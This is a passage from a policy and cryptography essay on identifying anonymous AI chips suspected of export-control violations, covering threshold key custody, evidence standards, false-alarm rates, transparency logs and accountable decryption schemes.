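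Giving both sides the same number of openers would not make them equal if the chips favoured one side. Baker and colleagues list untrusted designers and manufacturers as a severe problem for US-China verification. If an American manufacturer kept a secret way to identify its chips, American officials might identify Chinese operators' chips without the help of any Chinese opener. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn of an attack in the other direction. A state that extracted a chip's private key could fake the chip's location, so the chip's reports might never give anyone a reason to request an opening.

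### The root key ceremonies

The internet's domain name system has used shared key custody since 2010. The system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and digital signatures protect the answers against forgery. The chain of signatures starts with a root key, which the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), an American non-profit, keeps in secure hardware at two sites, in California and Virginia.

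Seven volunteers called crypto officers serve each site. They come from many countries and work for neither ICANN nor Verisign, the company that handles the routine signing of the root records. Each officer keeps a physical key to a safe-deposit box at the site, and the box contains smartcards that help activate the hardware. About four times a year, at least three of a site's officers meet ICANN staff there. The staff open the safes and follow a published script while an outside auditor watches, and anyone can watch the ceremony on a live video stream. The root key then signs the keys that Verisign will use for the next three months. Seven other volunteers hold cards for restoring the root key from a backup, and five of these volunteers are needed to restore it.

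ICANN's arrangement divides custody only partly. The signing hardware holds the complete root key, which three officers activate, whereas threshold decryption never assembles the key in one place. ICANN also physically holds the hardware and the safes, and both sites are under American law. In April 2020, when the pandemic kept officers from travelling, some sent their safe-deposit keys to ICANN's staff, who held the ceremony and signed nine months' worth of keys instead of the usual three. This kept the system working but left custody much less divided for that ceremony.

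Crypto officers also have a much easier task than openers would. They do the same thing at every ceremony, can publish nearly all of it and don't have to judge anyone's conduct. Openers would have to assess a suspicion against an unidentified company, sometimes in secret while an investigation continued. A secret opening could also leave no trace, whereas a forged root signature might come to light when someone used it.

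Openers could still borrow some of these practices, including named officers, a published script, a second site and more people than the quorum requires. Regular ceremonies could also suit non-urgent openings. If openers met in person once a month to consider all pending requests, a coordinator would find it harder to get their cooperation one at a time.

### Keeping the issuer and the registry separate

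A body that both admits chips and opens their reports has a conflict of interest. If it admitted a smuggler's chips by mistake, opening their reports would expose the mistake. If an operator complained about an improper opening, the body could punish it by delaying the admission of its new chips. A corrupt body with both the admission and opening keys could forge reports from chips that don't exist and then decide whether to open them.

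In the single-state arrangement, the Commerce Department might issue the membership credentials, since it already licenses exports. If it does, the opening share it would otherwise hold should go to another body. In the allied arrangement, a joint technical office could issue credentials while each government appointed its own opener. The United States and China would probably each want to admit their own chips and inspect the other's admissions.

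Even when enough keyholders approve an opening, the registry's keeper can veto it by refusing to look up the chip's owner or delaying the lookup. Belfield suggests that a registry could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The last four also run large data centres, so some of the records would come from companies that an opening might later implicate. Keeping synchronised copies in several countries would make obstruction harder. Each copy would show who owned which chips, but not which reports they had sent.

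### Where openers work and who replaces them

Putting each share in a different country does not guarantee that the openers are independent. An opener's parent company, staff and cloud provider may all answer to the same foreign government. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can make American communications providers hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. Seven American-owned data centres on four continents would therefore be a poor choice for storing seven shares. Designers should consider who can give orders to each opener as well as where its equipment is.

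The rules for replacing openers matter as much as the original selection. If any five of the seven openers can replace a colleague, five allies can remove the two who disagree with them. Letting each government or group fill its own seat, with staggered fixed terms, would be safer. The other openers could object to an unqualified candidate but could not choose the replacement.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that different kinds of chip updates could require different numbers of signatures, and that an update could change the approval rules for later updates. An opening scheme could similarly require more approvals to change its membership than to open a report, because a temporary majority could otherwise make itself permanent.

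### When the openers disagree

Some deadlocks happen because openers are absent and others because they refuse. Spare openers, deputies and response deadlines can deal with absence, but a refusal may mean the scheme is working as intended. If three of the seven openers find the evidence too weak, the report should stay closed. Openers who refuse should have to give reasons, so that the agency can return with better evidence and others can tell whether they are simply obstructing.

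Proposals for controlling chips have to put avoiding deadlock ahead of almost everything else, because the chips might otherwise stop working. In one design from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, every approver must sign a change to the rules, and each set of rules expires after a period such as three months. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones, so one government can't put the whole system at risk by refusing to sign. A deadlock over opening does much less damage, since one chip stays anonymous and all the others keep running. However, a government could still refuse every opening request in order to win concessions on something else, such as tariffs.

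Splitting the key among the openers cannot enforce a threshold that drops after a delay, for example from five openers to four after 30 days. If any four openers hold enough of the key to open a report on day 30, they can also open it on day 1. A timekeeper could hold back an extra piece of the key until the deadline, but it would be one more party to trust.

Even if the openers refused to identify the chip, the issuer could expel it without learning which chip it was, provided the scheme included a revocation method like EPID's.

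### One accountable authority or several

The main argument for a single public authority is that it would be clearly responsible for its decisions. When seven bodies share a decision, each may assume that the others checked the evidence, and each can later blame the others. A single authority makes it clear whom a legislature should question or an operator should sue. It can also act faster and costs less to run. O'Gara and colleagues argue that government bodies are better placed than companies to put safety ahead of commercial interests, which supports making the authority a public body.

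Accountability only works if someone can discover and punish abuse. A foreign operator can't vote the authority out, may have no standing in its courts, and might never find out about an opening. Ansari warns that many states would reject a concentrated power to disable chips remotely. The power to identify chips is less drastic, but a host state could object to it for the same reason.

A single authority is reasonable for a domestic scheme in which every operator can go to the same courts, especially if each opening also requires a key share held by a court. It is much harder to defend when most of the chips are abroad, as with those covered by American export controls. A scheme for chips abroad could make one public agency responsible for requesting every opening, publishing its reasons once secrecy is no longer necessary, and compensating operators for its mistakes. Separate bodies would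 hold the key shares, and those that answer to other governments would need enough shares between them to block an opening.

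## What evidence should allow an opening

Whoever holds the key shares needs a rule for when to use them. Smugglers stay anonymous if the rule is too strict, but honest operators permanently lose the secrecy they were promised if it is too loose. Nobody has written such a rule for AI chips, but laws on telephone records, wiretaps, export controls and internet piracy offer models.

### What software can check and what needs judgment

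Some violations are visible in the report itself. Software can confirm that the signature is valid, the report is fresh and the stated country is on the forbidden list, and anyone who repeats the check will get the same answer. It can also detect firmware that is not on the approved list, or two reports with the same hourly tag.

These checks establish what the chip signed, but not why. If the location comes from software on the operator's server, as in Fleet Intelligence, a report naming a forbidden country could result from a smuggled chip or a typing mistake. A competent smuggler would also keep the chip from signing such a report, so this trigger would mostly catch careless people.

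To show from the timing of a chip's replies that it was in a forbidden country, investigators would need a quick reply to a server in or near that country. A quick reply can "rule out that the chip is further away", as the researcher Erich Grunewald puts it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, but a slow one proves very little. If a chip takes 40 milliseconds to answer a server in Malaysia, it could be anywhere within about 4,000 kilometres, including in southern China or close to the server on a congested connection.

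Other evidence needs human judgment because it can appear even when no chips have moved. An informant who claims that a warehouse full of chips has left Malaysia may hold a grudge. A verifier may receive 500 fewer reports than the day before because a data centre lost power. A group of chips may suddenly be busiest at hours that suit a different time zone because the operator found a customer abroad.

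Under the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in May 2026, much would depend on whether officials consider a tip credible. Any tip they found credible would require a formal investigation within 60 days, and informants could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The reward might bring forward honest insiders, but it would give other people a reason to make accusations.

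Evidence such as a tip or missing reports often doesn't point to any particular report. A tip about a warehouse identifies a place or a company, so investigators would learn more from inspecting it than from opening reports. If reports are missing, there is nothing to open. An opening is useful when investigators can explain why they suspect one particular report out of the 2.4 million that the example fleet sends each day.

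### Rules that identify a cheat without any authority

In 1988, David Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor proposed electronic cash that keeps honest customers anonymous but identifies anyone who spends the same coin twice. No authority needs an opening key. Later versions hide the customer's identity in a straight line, as in secret sharing. When the customer spends the coin, the shop picks a random position and the customer must reveal the line's height there. Spending the coin twice reveals the two points needed to find the identity.

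For chips, each hour could play the part of a coin. Suppose a chip's identity is 4, its secret slope for this hour is 6, and the numbers wrap around at 11. The verifier sends the position 2, and the chip answers $4 + 6 \cdot 2 = 16$, which reduces to 5. If the chip files another report in the same hour and the verifier sends the position 5, the answer is $4 + 6 \cdot 5 = 34$, which reduces to 1. Anyone who has both answers can now compute

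$$\text{slope} = \frac{1-5}{5-2} = 6, \qquad \text{identity} = 5 - 6 \cdot 2 = 4 \pmod{11}$$

The chip would also have to prove in zero knowledge that it used the right line. This method would expose a chip that files reports for other chips that have left the data centre. It could also expose an honest chip that crashed after reporting and then reported again, unless the designers made the chip reuse its first answer.

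Few other chip violations fit this method, which relies on the cheat signing two messages that an honest signer would never both sign. A chip in a forbidden country needs to sign only one report, and its new owner can withhold it. Faking a location or renting the chip to a forbidden customer doesn't produce a conflicting signature either. The method also leaves no room for an explanation, because nobody can hide the identity again once both signed messages are out.

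### When five alarms in six are false

For most violations, verifiers would have to rely on tests that sometimes make mistakes. Suppose smugglers have diverted 20 of the 100,000 chips in the example fleet. A test catches 99 per cent of diverted chips and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. It will flag about $0.99 \cdot 20 = 19.8$ diverted chips and $0.001 \cdot 99{,}980 \approx 100$ honest ones. The probability that a flagged chip is a diverted one is

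$$\frac{19.8}{19.8 + 99.98} \approx 0.165$$

Only about one in six chips that the test flags has been diverted. Undiverted chips outnumber diverted ones by about 5,000 to one, so even a very low error rate produces more false alarms than true ones. For nine out of ten alarms to be true, the test could wrongly flag only about one undiverted chip in 45,000.

After a single round of testing, automatic opening would therefore expose five honest chips for every diverted one. If the test ran on every hourly report and its errors were independent, it would raise about 2,400 false alarms a day. Within a year, all but about 16 honest chips would have triggered at least one, so automatic opening would have exposed almost the entire fleet. In practice, the same faults would often flag the same chips repeatedly, so automatic opening would expose fewer of them.

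The share of alarms that are true also depends on how common smuggling is. If 2,000 of the chips had been diverted, about 95 per cent of the same test's alarms would be true. Nobody knows the real figure, and Grunewald told Transformer that smuggled shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. Because chips can move in large batches, 20 alarms from one place in one week are more suspicious than 20 scattered ones. However, a faulty software update could also cause a cluster.

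A further check helps greatly if it is independent of the first. Suppose it confirms 99 per cent of the diverted chips that the test flagged and clears 99 per cent of the honest ones. About 20 diverted chips and one honest chip would remain flagged. But if both checks compare reports with the same registry, an error in the registry will cause both to err. An alarm should therefore start an inquiry, and the opening should wait for other evidence. Automatic identification is defensible only for violations that almost never happen by accident with honest chips, such as reporting twice in an hour.

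### What the law requires in similar cases

Existing laws set very different conditions for obtaining a name or a record:

| Power | Who approves it | What officials need | Does the target find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US subpoena for a customer's name | An agency, grand jury or trial court | Relevance to an investigation | Officials need not say |
| US court order for other customer records | A judge | Specific facts that give reasonable grounds | Officials need not say |
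| US wiretap order | A judge | Probable cause, and a reason why ordinary methods won't work | Normally, after it ends |
| US export-control subpoena | The Commerce Department | Relevance to an investigation | Yes, if the target receives the subpoena |
| US end-use check | The Commerce Department, usually with the host country's cooperation | No suspicion needed | Yes |
| Naming an internet user in France | No outside approval for a first offence | A suspected copyright offence | Yes, through a warning |

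The US Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* covers telephone, internet and cloud companies. Investigators can obtain a customer's name, address, payment details and temporary network address with a subpoena. For most other records, apart from the contents of messages, they can get a court order by offering "specific and articulable facts" that show reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. USENIX's *Section 2703(d) Court Orders*, a conference slide, explains that this standard is lower than probable cause, but that a judge must examine the facts, which a subpoena does not require.

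The federal wiretap statute is much stricter. The judge must find probable cause that someone is committing a crime the statute lists, and must also find that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. An order lasts up to 30 days unless it is renewed, and investigators must limit how much unrelated conversation they record.

Export controls give officials more freedom. The Commerce Department can subpoena business records itself and needs a court only if the recipient refuses. Officials can also visit a foreign buyer to check that the goods are where they should be. These end-use checks work best without warning. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill mentions only "periodic" inspections, which could give a company time to move its chips before inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the wording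 does allow inspections on a predictable schedule.

The European example is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), case C-470/21. Copyright holders in France collected the internet addresses of suspected file sharers, and a public authority called Hadopi obtained the matching names from internet providers. The Court allowed this on several conditions:

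- Providers must keep names, internet addresses and traffic data in "genuinely watertight" separation.
- Officials may use the data only to identify suspects and take action against them, and may not track which websites they visit.
- If someone offends repeatedly, a court or independent body must approve before officials link the person's name to the works they shared. This review "cannot be entirely automated".
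- An independent body must regularly check the system for abuse and for how reliably it detects offences.

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group and one of the applicants who lost the case, objects in *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) that the ruling permits mass, automated identification for petty purposes without prior review by a court. This fairly describes how the ruling treats first offences. According to eucrim, a European criminal law journal, the French court that referred the case had called prior review nearly impracticable because Hadopi made so many requests. That argument would be weak for AI chips. If a scheme opens a few dozen reports a month, a person can decide on each one, and if it has too many openings to review, it should open fewer reports.

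Opening a chip's report is like finding the name behind an internet address, which both legal systems can allow without a judge's approval. Chip operators are also companies, which have a weaker claim to privacy than people do. Both points suggest a low standard of evidence. But an internet provider already knows its customer's name, whereas nobody in the chip scheme knows the operator's name until the openers act. Operators may have agreed to report only because of this anonymity, which would be a reason for a higher standard.

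A sensible compromise would require specific facts about the report to be opened and approval from someone independent of the investigation. Tracing reveals a chip's history, so it should meet a standard closer to the one for wiretaps and have a time limit. The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned similarly when it required more review for data that reveal more about a person. Its demand for reliability checks would also suit chips, because a judge cannot weigh an alarm without knowing how often the test that raised it is wrong.

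### The duty to report suspected diversion

The exact terms of the Chip Security Act's duty to report suspected diversion were still unpublished on 4 December 2026. Eastland says the bill changed very little in the final negotiations, but its earlier versions differ.

The May 2025 text would require anyone with an export licence to "promptly report" credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or had gone to a different user. The version a House committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, is broader. It would require a report to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, whenever a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

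A later version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* by Huizenga (2026), the bill's House sponsor, provides only that the department's final rule "may include" this duty. Both 2026 versions cover evidence of tampering and allow a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Huizenga's version also requires the department to ask the public who should have to report.

"Credible information" requires some reason for suspicion, whereas a mechanism can "fail to confirm" a chip's location because a cable has come loose. In the example fleet, about 1,000 chips may be down for repairs, and they would produce far more of these failures than 20 diverted chips would. The time allowed for checks and repairs would keep many of these failures from reaching the government.

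Anonymous reporting also fits the 2026 wording poorly, because the verifier cannot tell which chip has failed to report. Operators know which of their chips have stopped working, so the department could require them to report those failures. But this would depend on operators being honest, and a smuggler would not report them.

### From a suspicious report to a challenge

An opening procedure could have six stages, each giving investigators a chance to find a mistake before it does more harm. In the running example, the verifier has received a report that has a valid signature and lists a forbidden location.

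The verifier first preserves the complete signed report, the list of forbidden countries in force that day and a copy of the registry. This reveals nobody's identity, so it needs no approval. Under a similar provision in the US Code, a provider must keep records for 90 days if the government asks, and for another 90 if the government renews the request, while investigators seek permission to see them. If the openers generate a new key, they must keep their shares of the old one until every pending case is over.

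**Investigators should invite an explanation.** They cannot write to an unknown operator, but they can send all operators the time, the country and a hash of the report. An honest operator can search its own logs, claim the report and correct the mistake without exposing its other reports. In the base-rate example, if honest operators explained 90 of the 100 false alarms and smugglers said nothing, about two in three of the remaining flagged chips would be diverted, up from one in six. The invitation would also warn smugglers, so investigators should be able to ask a judge for permission to skip it.

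The agency applies to a court or another independent body for permission to open signed reports. Its application should contain the reports, the reason for suspicion, the test's measured error rates and an explanation of why an inspection or a request for business records would not be enough. The openers receive the same application and check the signatures and locations themselves. The permission covers only the listed reports and expires if the openers have not acted by a set date.

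Five openers open the report to identify the chip. Only the investigators on the case receive the owner's name, and they may not use it for any other purpose, such as trade negotiations or tax inquiries.

Once secrecy no longer helps the investigation, the owner should receive the report, the proof and the reasons for the opening. The American law on customer records does not require officials to notify the customer, but the wiretap statute normally requires notice within 90 days of the end of the order. A chip scheme should follow the wiretap rule, because operators can't complain about openings they never hear of. Publishing decisions is a separate safeguard.

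The owner should be able to challenge the result of an opening. It might argue that the openers named the wrong chip, that the registry was out of date, or that the report had an innocent cause. Anyone can settle the first dispute by checking the proof, and sales records can help show whether the registry was out of date. The owner can also show that it still has the chip by having the chip sign a new random number in front of an inspector, though this proves only where the chip is now.

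### Proving that a chip did not sign

An operator sometimes needs to prove that a report wasn't its own without revealing who sent it. For example, a competitor might tell the press that a report from a forbidden country came from one of the operator's chips. Opening the report could disprove this, but it would expose the real sender.

Ishida and colleagues introduced group signatures with deniability for this purpose. *Lattice-Based Group Signatures* (2018) adds deniability to a scheme whose members can join and leave. One procedure lets the opening authority prove that a particular member did not make a signature, and another lets a judge check the proof. The proof must always pass for anyone except the real signer. Nobody should be able to produce a valid signature for which the proof fails for an honest member or passes for the real signer.

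The small ElGamal example from threshold decryption shows how openers could do something similar. The opening key was 7, the report contained $(9, 18)$ and the chip's identity was 16. Suppose the owner of a chip with identity 18 wants a denial. The openers take these steps:

1. They divide the second number in the report by 18, which gives $(9, 1)$.
2. Each opener raises both numbers to a secret random power, and they multiply the results together. If the powers add up to 3, this gives $(9^3, 1^3) = (16, 1)$.
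3. They decrypt the new pair in the usual way. The mask is $16^7 = 18$, and dividing 1 by 18 modulo 23 gives 9.

If the identities had matched, the answer would have been 1, whatever random powers the openers chose. For the real sender, dividing 18 by 16 gives 4, the scrambled pair is $(16, 18)$, and the answer is $18/18 = 1$. An answer other than 1 proves the chip did not sign, provided each opener proves it followed the steps. The 9 reveals nothing else, because different random powers could have produced any other possible value except 1.

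Denials need the same approval as openings. If the openers issued denials for 99,999 of the 100,000 chips, everyone would know which chip had sent the report. An operator with 500 chips would need 500 denials to clear itself, and if it got only 499, observers would conclude that the remaining chip had sent the report.

Some schemes also let members issue their own denials, so operators would not have to depend on the openers' goodwill. But a government could then demand a denial from every operator and identify the sender as the one that didn't provide it. *Concept and Construction of Group Signature with self-proof capacity* (2023) describes one such scheme, whose denials are sound only if each member has just one key.

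### What an opened identity proves

A correct opening proves that a particular chip's key signed a particular report, but not that the report was true. If software on the server supplied the wrong country, the chip will have signed a false statement. If someone has extracted the key from a chip, an opening will name that chip even when another device made the signature.

Once investigators have identified a chip, they rely on the registry to find its owner. If one entry in a hundred is out of date, 1,000 chips in the example fleet will be registered to the wrong company, 50 times the number of diverted chips. Wrong entries are probably even more common among flagged chips, because an unrecorded but legitimate sale or move can look just like diversion. Investigators should treat the registered owner as the first party to question, and a penalty should require other evidence.

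Even a correct entry may name a company that has since disappeared. In the usual pattern that Grunewald describes, a shell company or distributor legally imports GPUs into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears. The opening would give investigators the company's name and perhaps the seller that dealt with it. The seller's records might show who paid for the chips, which is more useful than the name alone.

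The owner may also not know what the chip was doing. Cloud companies rent out their chips, and several customers may use the same one in a day. The Standard reports that some Chinese firms rent computing power in overseas data centres instead of buying chips. TecnoAndroid likewise distinguishes between knowing where a chip is and knowing who uses it, and notes that new American rules on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026.

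If a forbidden customer rents a chip in a permitted country, every location report is true and nothing triggers an opening. Even if investigators had another reason to open a report, they would learn only which cloud company to ask for customer records. The US Code lets American investigators obtain a customer's name from a cloud provider with a subpoena, but that customer may be a front for someone else.

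### When investigators cannot wait

One objection to a six-stage procedure is that chips can disappear before officials complete it. If opening a report takes a month, a shell company has time to empty its warehouse and close its bank account.

The preserved report still contains the chip's identity after a delay, but investigators lose the chance to stop the rest of a shipment, seize money or question people before they leave. If the report comes from inside China, American officials can't seize the chip there however quickly they identify it. Speed matters more when other chips from the same order are still in a country that will cooperate.

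An urgent procedure could skip the invitation to explain and have a duty judge decide the same day. It should still require five openers, a complete signed report, and enough time for the openers to check the file. Investigators would then have to submit a full application within a short period. Under the federal wiretap statute, officers who start listening in an emergency without an order have 48 hours to apply for one.

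If approval for an urgent opening were later refused, investigators could be barred from using the name but would still know it. Urgent openings therefore need closer scrutiny afterwards. American law on emergency disclosures by communications companies offers a model. According to Combs Waterkotte's *Chapter 121*, a law firm's copy of the statute, reports to Congress must give the number of accounts involved and summarise the basis for disclosure in investigations that closed without charges. A similar count of urgent openings that led to no charges would show whether officials were overusing the exception.

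If the scheme included EPID's revocation by signature, the issuer could disable the suspect chip within minutes and leave the decision about opening for later. A mistake would still do harm if it interrupted an honest customer's training run, but the issuer could reverse it by taking the signature off the revocation list.

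## Making every opening leave a record

If openers published a list of the reports they opened, outsiders could not tell whether it was complete. Website owners had a similar problem with the companies that issue security certificates. Public logs now help them find certificates that should not have been issued, and similar logs could record openings.

### How a transparency log works

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate that identifies a public key as the bank's. Companies called certification authorities issue these certificates. If a careless or hacked authority gave a stranger a certificate in the bank's name, the bank might never find out. Under the Certificate Transparency system, authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and site owners watch the logs for certificates they did not request.

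Laurie, Messeri and Stradling explain in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that certificate logs let the people affected by a bad certificate discover it, though they don't stop an authority from issuing one. Laurie and his colleagues intend browsers eventually to refuse any certificate that is not in a log, which gives authorities a strong reason to submit all their certificates. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp. If the certificate never appears in the log, that timestamp is evidence against the log's operator.

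The operator arranges the entries in a hash tree. It hashes each entry, then hashes neighbouring results together in pairs until a single hash, the root, is left. For four entries with hashes $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the tree is

$$g = H(a, b), \qquad h = H(c, d), \qquad k = H(g, h)$$

Changing any entry would change the root, $k$. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies $d$ and $g$, which together form an inclusion proof. A reader hashes the entry to get $c$, combines it with $d$, combines the result with $g$ and compares the answer with $k$. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log with 1,024 entries, or $2^{10}$, contains ten hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, it takes up 320 bytes. A scheme that opened 40 chip reports a month would take just over two years to fill such a log.

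A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose three more entries arrive, with combined hash $l$. The new root is $H(k, l)$, so a reader who saved $k$ needs only $l$ to check that the first four entries are unchanged.

An operator could still keep two versions of the log and show them to different people, since each version would pass its own checks. Laurie and colleagues therefore treat each log as a trusted third party and leave the remedy to other work. One option is to appoint independent witnesses, who remember the last root and sign a new one only after receiving a consistency proof. If readers accepted only roots signed by five of seven witnesses, two conflicting roots would need ten signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness would never do. Witnesses hold no secrets, so operators' associations and host states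 could serve even if nobody trusted them with a share of the opening key.

### A device that decrypts only logged requests

A certificate is useful only if browsers accept it, so an authority gains little by keeping one out of the logs. But a spy can use the name behind a chip's report without showing it to anyone. Openings therefore need a stronger rule, under which nobody can decrypt a report without first making a log entry.

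Ryan (2017), in *Making Decryption Accountable*, compares this with an arrangement he had as a teenager. When he went out, he left his parents a sealed envelope saying where he would be. They could open it if he failed to come home, and if he came back on time he could see that they hadn't. His digital version puts the decryption key inside a hardware device that never releases it. To decrypt something, the key holder takes these steps:

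1. It asks the device for the last log root the device has seen.
2. It enters its request in the log, which produces a new root.
3. It obtains an inclusion proof for the request, and a consistency proof that the new log extends the old one.
4. It gives the request, the new root and both proofs to the device.
5. The device checks the proofs, decrypts and stores the new root in place of the old one.

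Because the device stores the new root, nobody can delete the request and keep using the device. But a dishonest key holder could still keep a private log for the device and show the public a different one. To expose this, the device also signs its current root together with a value that nobody could have predicted, such as the date and that day's closing figure from a stock exchange. The public can then check that the root belongs to the log they have been reading. Ryan writes that if the key holder denies the public access to the device or the log, the public should assume that the agreement has broken down.

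Each entry can contain a hash of the encrypted item, which lets the people who created that item recognise it. The entries can instead contain values that nobody can match to an item, so the public learns only how many decryptions took place.

Ryan's design depends on the device working as described. If the manufacturer kept a copy of the key, or a thief extracted it, either could decrypt without leaving a trace. He suggests that an international group of companies with reputations to protect could build the device together. For AI chips, each of the seven openers could keep its share in a device from a different manufacturer, so that an attacker would have to break five of them. The openers would have to generate their shares inside the devices and give up ordinary backups, because anyone with a share on a thumb drive could use it without creating a log entry.

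Logging need not make decryption slow. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), a team that includes Ryan, built a version in which decryption took about 5.5 milliseconds with 300,000 entries in the log, and identifying a dishonest decryptor took at most 69 milliseconds. At 5.5 milliseconds each, one device could decrypt a day's 2.4 million chip reports in under four hours. A log would record these decryptions but would not limit how many reports the openers could decrypt.

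### Publishing a warrant to make it work

Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, propose limits of that kind for access to encrypted messages, and they try to do without trusted hardware or a stored master key. After a judge approves a warrant, investigators have to activate it by publishing, in a public ledger, a proof that it respects limits agreed in advance, such as a maximum number of targets or of decrypted messages. They also have to publish some information about the warrant there, and a fixed public rule determines how much.

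In the first version, investigators can read only messages sent after a warrant is activated. Activation places an encrypted form of the warrant in the ledger. Each sender's software fetches the encrypted warrant and uses it to encrypt every message a second time. If the warrant covers the message, investigators can recover the text from the second encryption. Otherwise they learn nothing. The sender never finds out whether the warrant covered the message. This version depends on a ledger that shows everyone the same current entries.

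Opening a suspicious chip report means decrypting a message sent before the warrant existed, which is much harder. The sender would have to encrypt the message so that anyone with proof that a valid warrant had since appeared in the ledger could decrypt it. Cryptographers call this witness encryption. Green and colleagues need an especially strong form of it, which is unlikely to exist for arbitrary conditions. They also prove that if any system meets their definition for past messages, such encryption must exist for a condition tied to that system's rules. Some special case might turn out to be easy, but they think the result may mean that access to past messages is inherently open to abuse.

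The forward-looking version could still suit AI chips if the suspicious category is known in advance. An agency could activate one standing order covering every report that states a forbidden country, and chips would fetch the order before reporting. If the published information had to include the countries, the agency could not secretly add a permitted one. Message-dependent opening lacks this protection because a dishonest admitter can hand over tokens in private. Verifiers would have to reject reports based on an outdated order, because a smuggler who controls the chip's network connection could keep newer orders from reaching the chip. However, every report would require a general-purpose secure computation. Green and colleagues present their work as a test of feasibility and do not propose deploying it.

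### Sealed court orders with an expiry date

Courts already have to account for actions that must stay secret for a time. In 2016, Google received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement agencies for data on 57,392 accounts. Judges often seal the orders behind such requests and forbid the company from telling the customer. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, has complained that courts forget many of these orders, so temporary seals become permanent.

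*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park et al., 2018) proposes that judges post a commitment to each order on a public ledger. To make the commitment, the judge adds a long random number to the order and publishes the hash of both. The hash reveals nothing about the order, but the judge can't later substitute a different order, because it would produce a different hash. The judge also posts the date the order's seal expires, and should publish the order and the random number on that date. If the judge forgets, anyone can see that the order is overdue.

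The investigating agency posts a commitment to the request it sends to the company, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches an order. If naming the order would reveal too much, the proof can show only that the request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders. The company posts a similar commitment and proof for the data it returns. These steps would make forgery harder. A Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 was accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. Under this system, requests based on forged orders would have no matching court commitment.

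To produce statistics, each judge splits a figure, such as the number of orders issued, into 12 random-looking shares and sends one to each of 12 federal appeals courts. The courts jointly compute the national total without learning any judge's figure, as long as at least one court is honest.

Frankle and colleagues measured these costs on a single computer with 16 processor cores:

| Task | Cost |
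|---|---|
| Size of a proof | 287 bytes |
| Producing a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking a proof | A few milliseconds, or up to 0.34 seconds when it refers to 1,000 orders |
| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges through the 12 appeals courts | Under 20 seconds |
| Adding up figures from 300 judges who compute directly with each other | Nearly 8 minutes |

Counting the judges who exceeded a given number took much longer, up to tens of minutes. All the simulated courts ran on the same machine, so delays between real courts would add to these times.

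A chip scheme could adopt the commitments and expiry dates almost unchanged. Seven openers who all receive every application can count the applications themselves, so the scheme would need joint computation only if courts or agencies in several countries kept separate figures they didn't want to share.

### Certificates that may or may not be traceable

Frankle and colleagues rely on judges to post honestly. *Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow* (Kohlweiss and Miers, 2015) instead lets each member of a group check afterwards whether the authority could identify that member's signatures.

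Members regularly receive new certificates, each containing an encryption key. In every signature, a member must encrypt its identity under that key and prove that it has done so. If the member is under investigation, the key is a disguised copy of the authority's own key. Otherwise it is a disguised copy of a dummy key that nobody can decrypt with, and members can't tell which kind they have.

With the small numbers used earlier, let the authority's public key be 13, with the private key 7, and let the dummy key be 6. To disguise a key, the authority raises it and the base, 2, to a random power, here 4. The two possible certificates are

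$$\text{traced: } (2^4, 13^4) = (16, 18), \qquad \text{untraced: } (2^4, 6^4) = (16, 8)$$

A chip with identity 16 picks the random number 2 for its report. It squares both parts of the key and multiplies the second by 16. The result is $(3, 9)$ under the traced certificate and $(3, 12)$ under the untraced one. The authority computes the mask $3^7 = 2$ in both cases. Dividing 9 by 2 gives 16, the chip's identity, but dividing 12 by 2 gives 6, a meaningless value.

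After the certificate expires, the authority reveals the random power, 4. An untraced chip computes $6^4 = 8$, which confirms that its reports were unreadable. The authority can't pass off a traced certificate as untraced, because $6^4$ is not 18. This assumes nobody knows the private half of the dummy key, so the designers would have to generate the key in a way that convinced everyone of this.

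In **forward tracing**, as just described, the authority switches keys when the suspect chip renews its certificate, and can identify only the reports the chip makes after that. **Backward tracing** can also identify earlier reports. The chip and the authority each hold a share of the private key for the chip's reports, and the chip gives the authority an encrypted copy of its share. At each renewal, the authority sends the chip a disguised ciphertext to decrypt, which is the chip's encrypted share if an investigation has begun and an encrypted zero otherwise. The chip can't tell which it received until the authority reveals the random numbers it used.

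An AI chip would therefore have to renew its certificate on schedule, answer these decryption requests and prove that it had answered correctly. The chip or its operator would have to keep old certificates to check them later. In the forward-tracing scheme, each signature takes 11 to 45 kilobytes, or 26 to 108 gigabytes a day for the example fleet. That is over 30 times as much as in the scheme of Boneh and colleagues. Kohlweiss and Miers call their construction mostly theoretical.

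The scheme also requires the authority to choose which chips to trace, whereas a suspicious report comes from a chip nobody has identified. If that chip had an untraced certificate, no quorum could open the report. Backward tracing could recover the identity only if investigators already suspected the right chip and it renewed its certificate again, so a smuggler who switched the chip off first would keep its history secret. The scheme is therefore better suited to cases that begin with a named suspect, where ordinary tracing tokens would leave no sign of their use.

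### What a record of chip openings would contain

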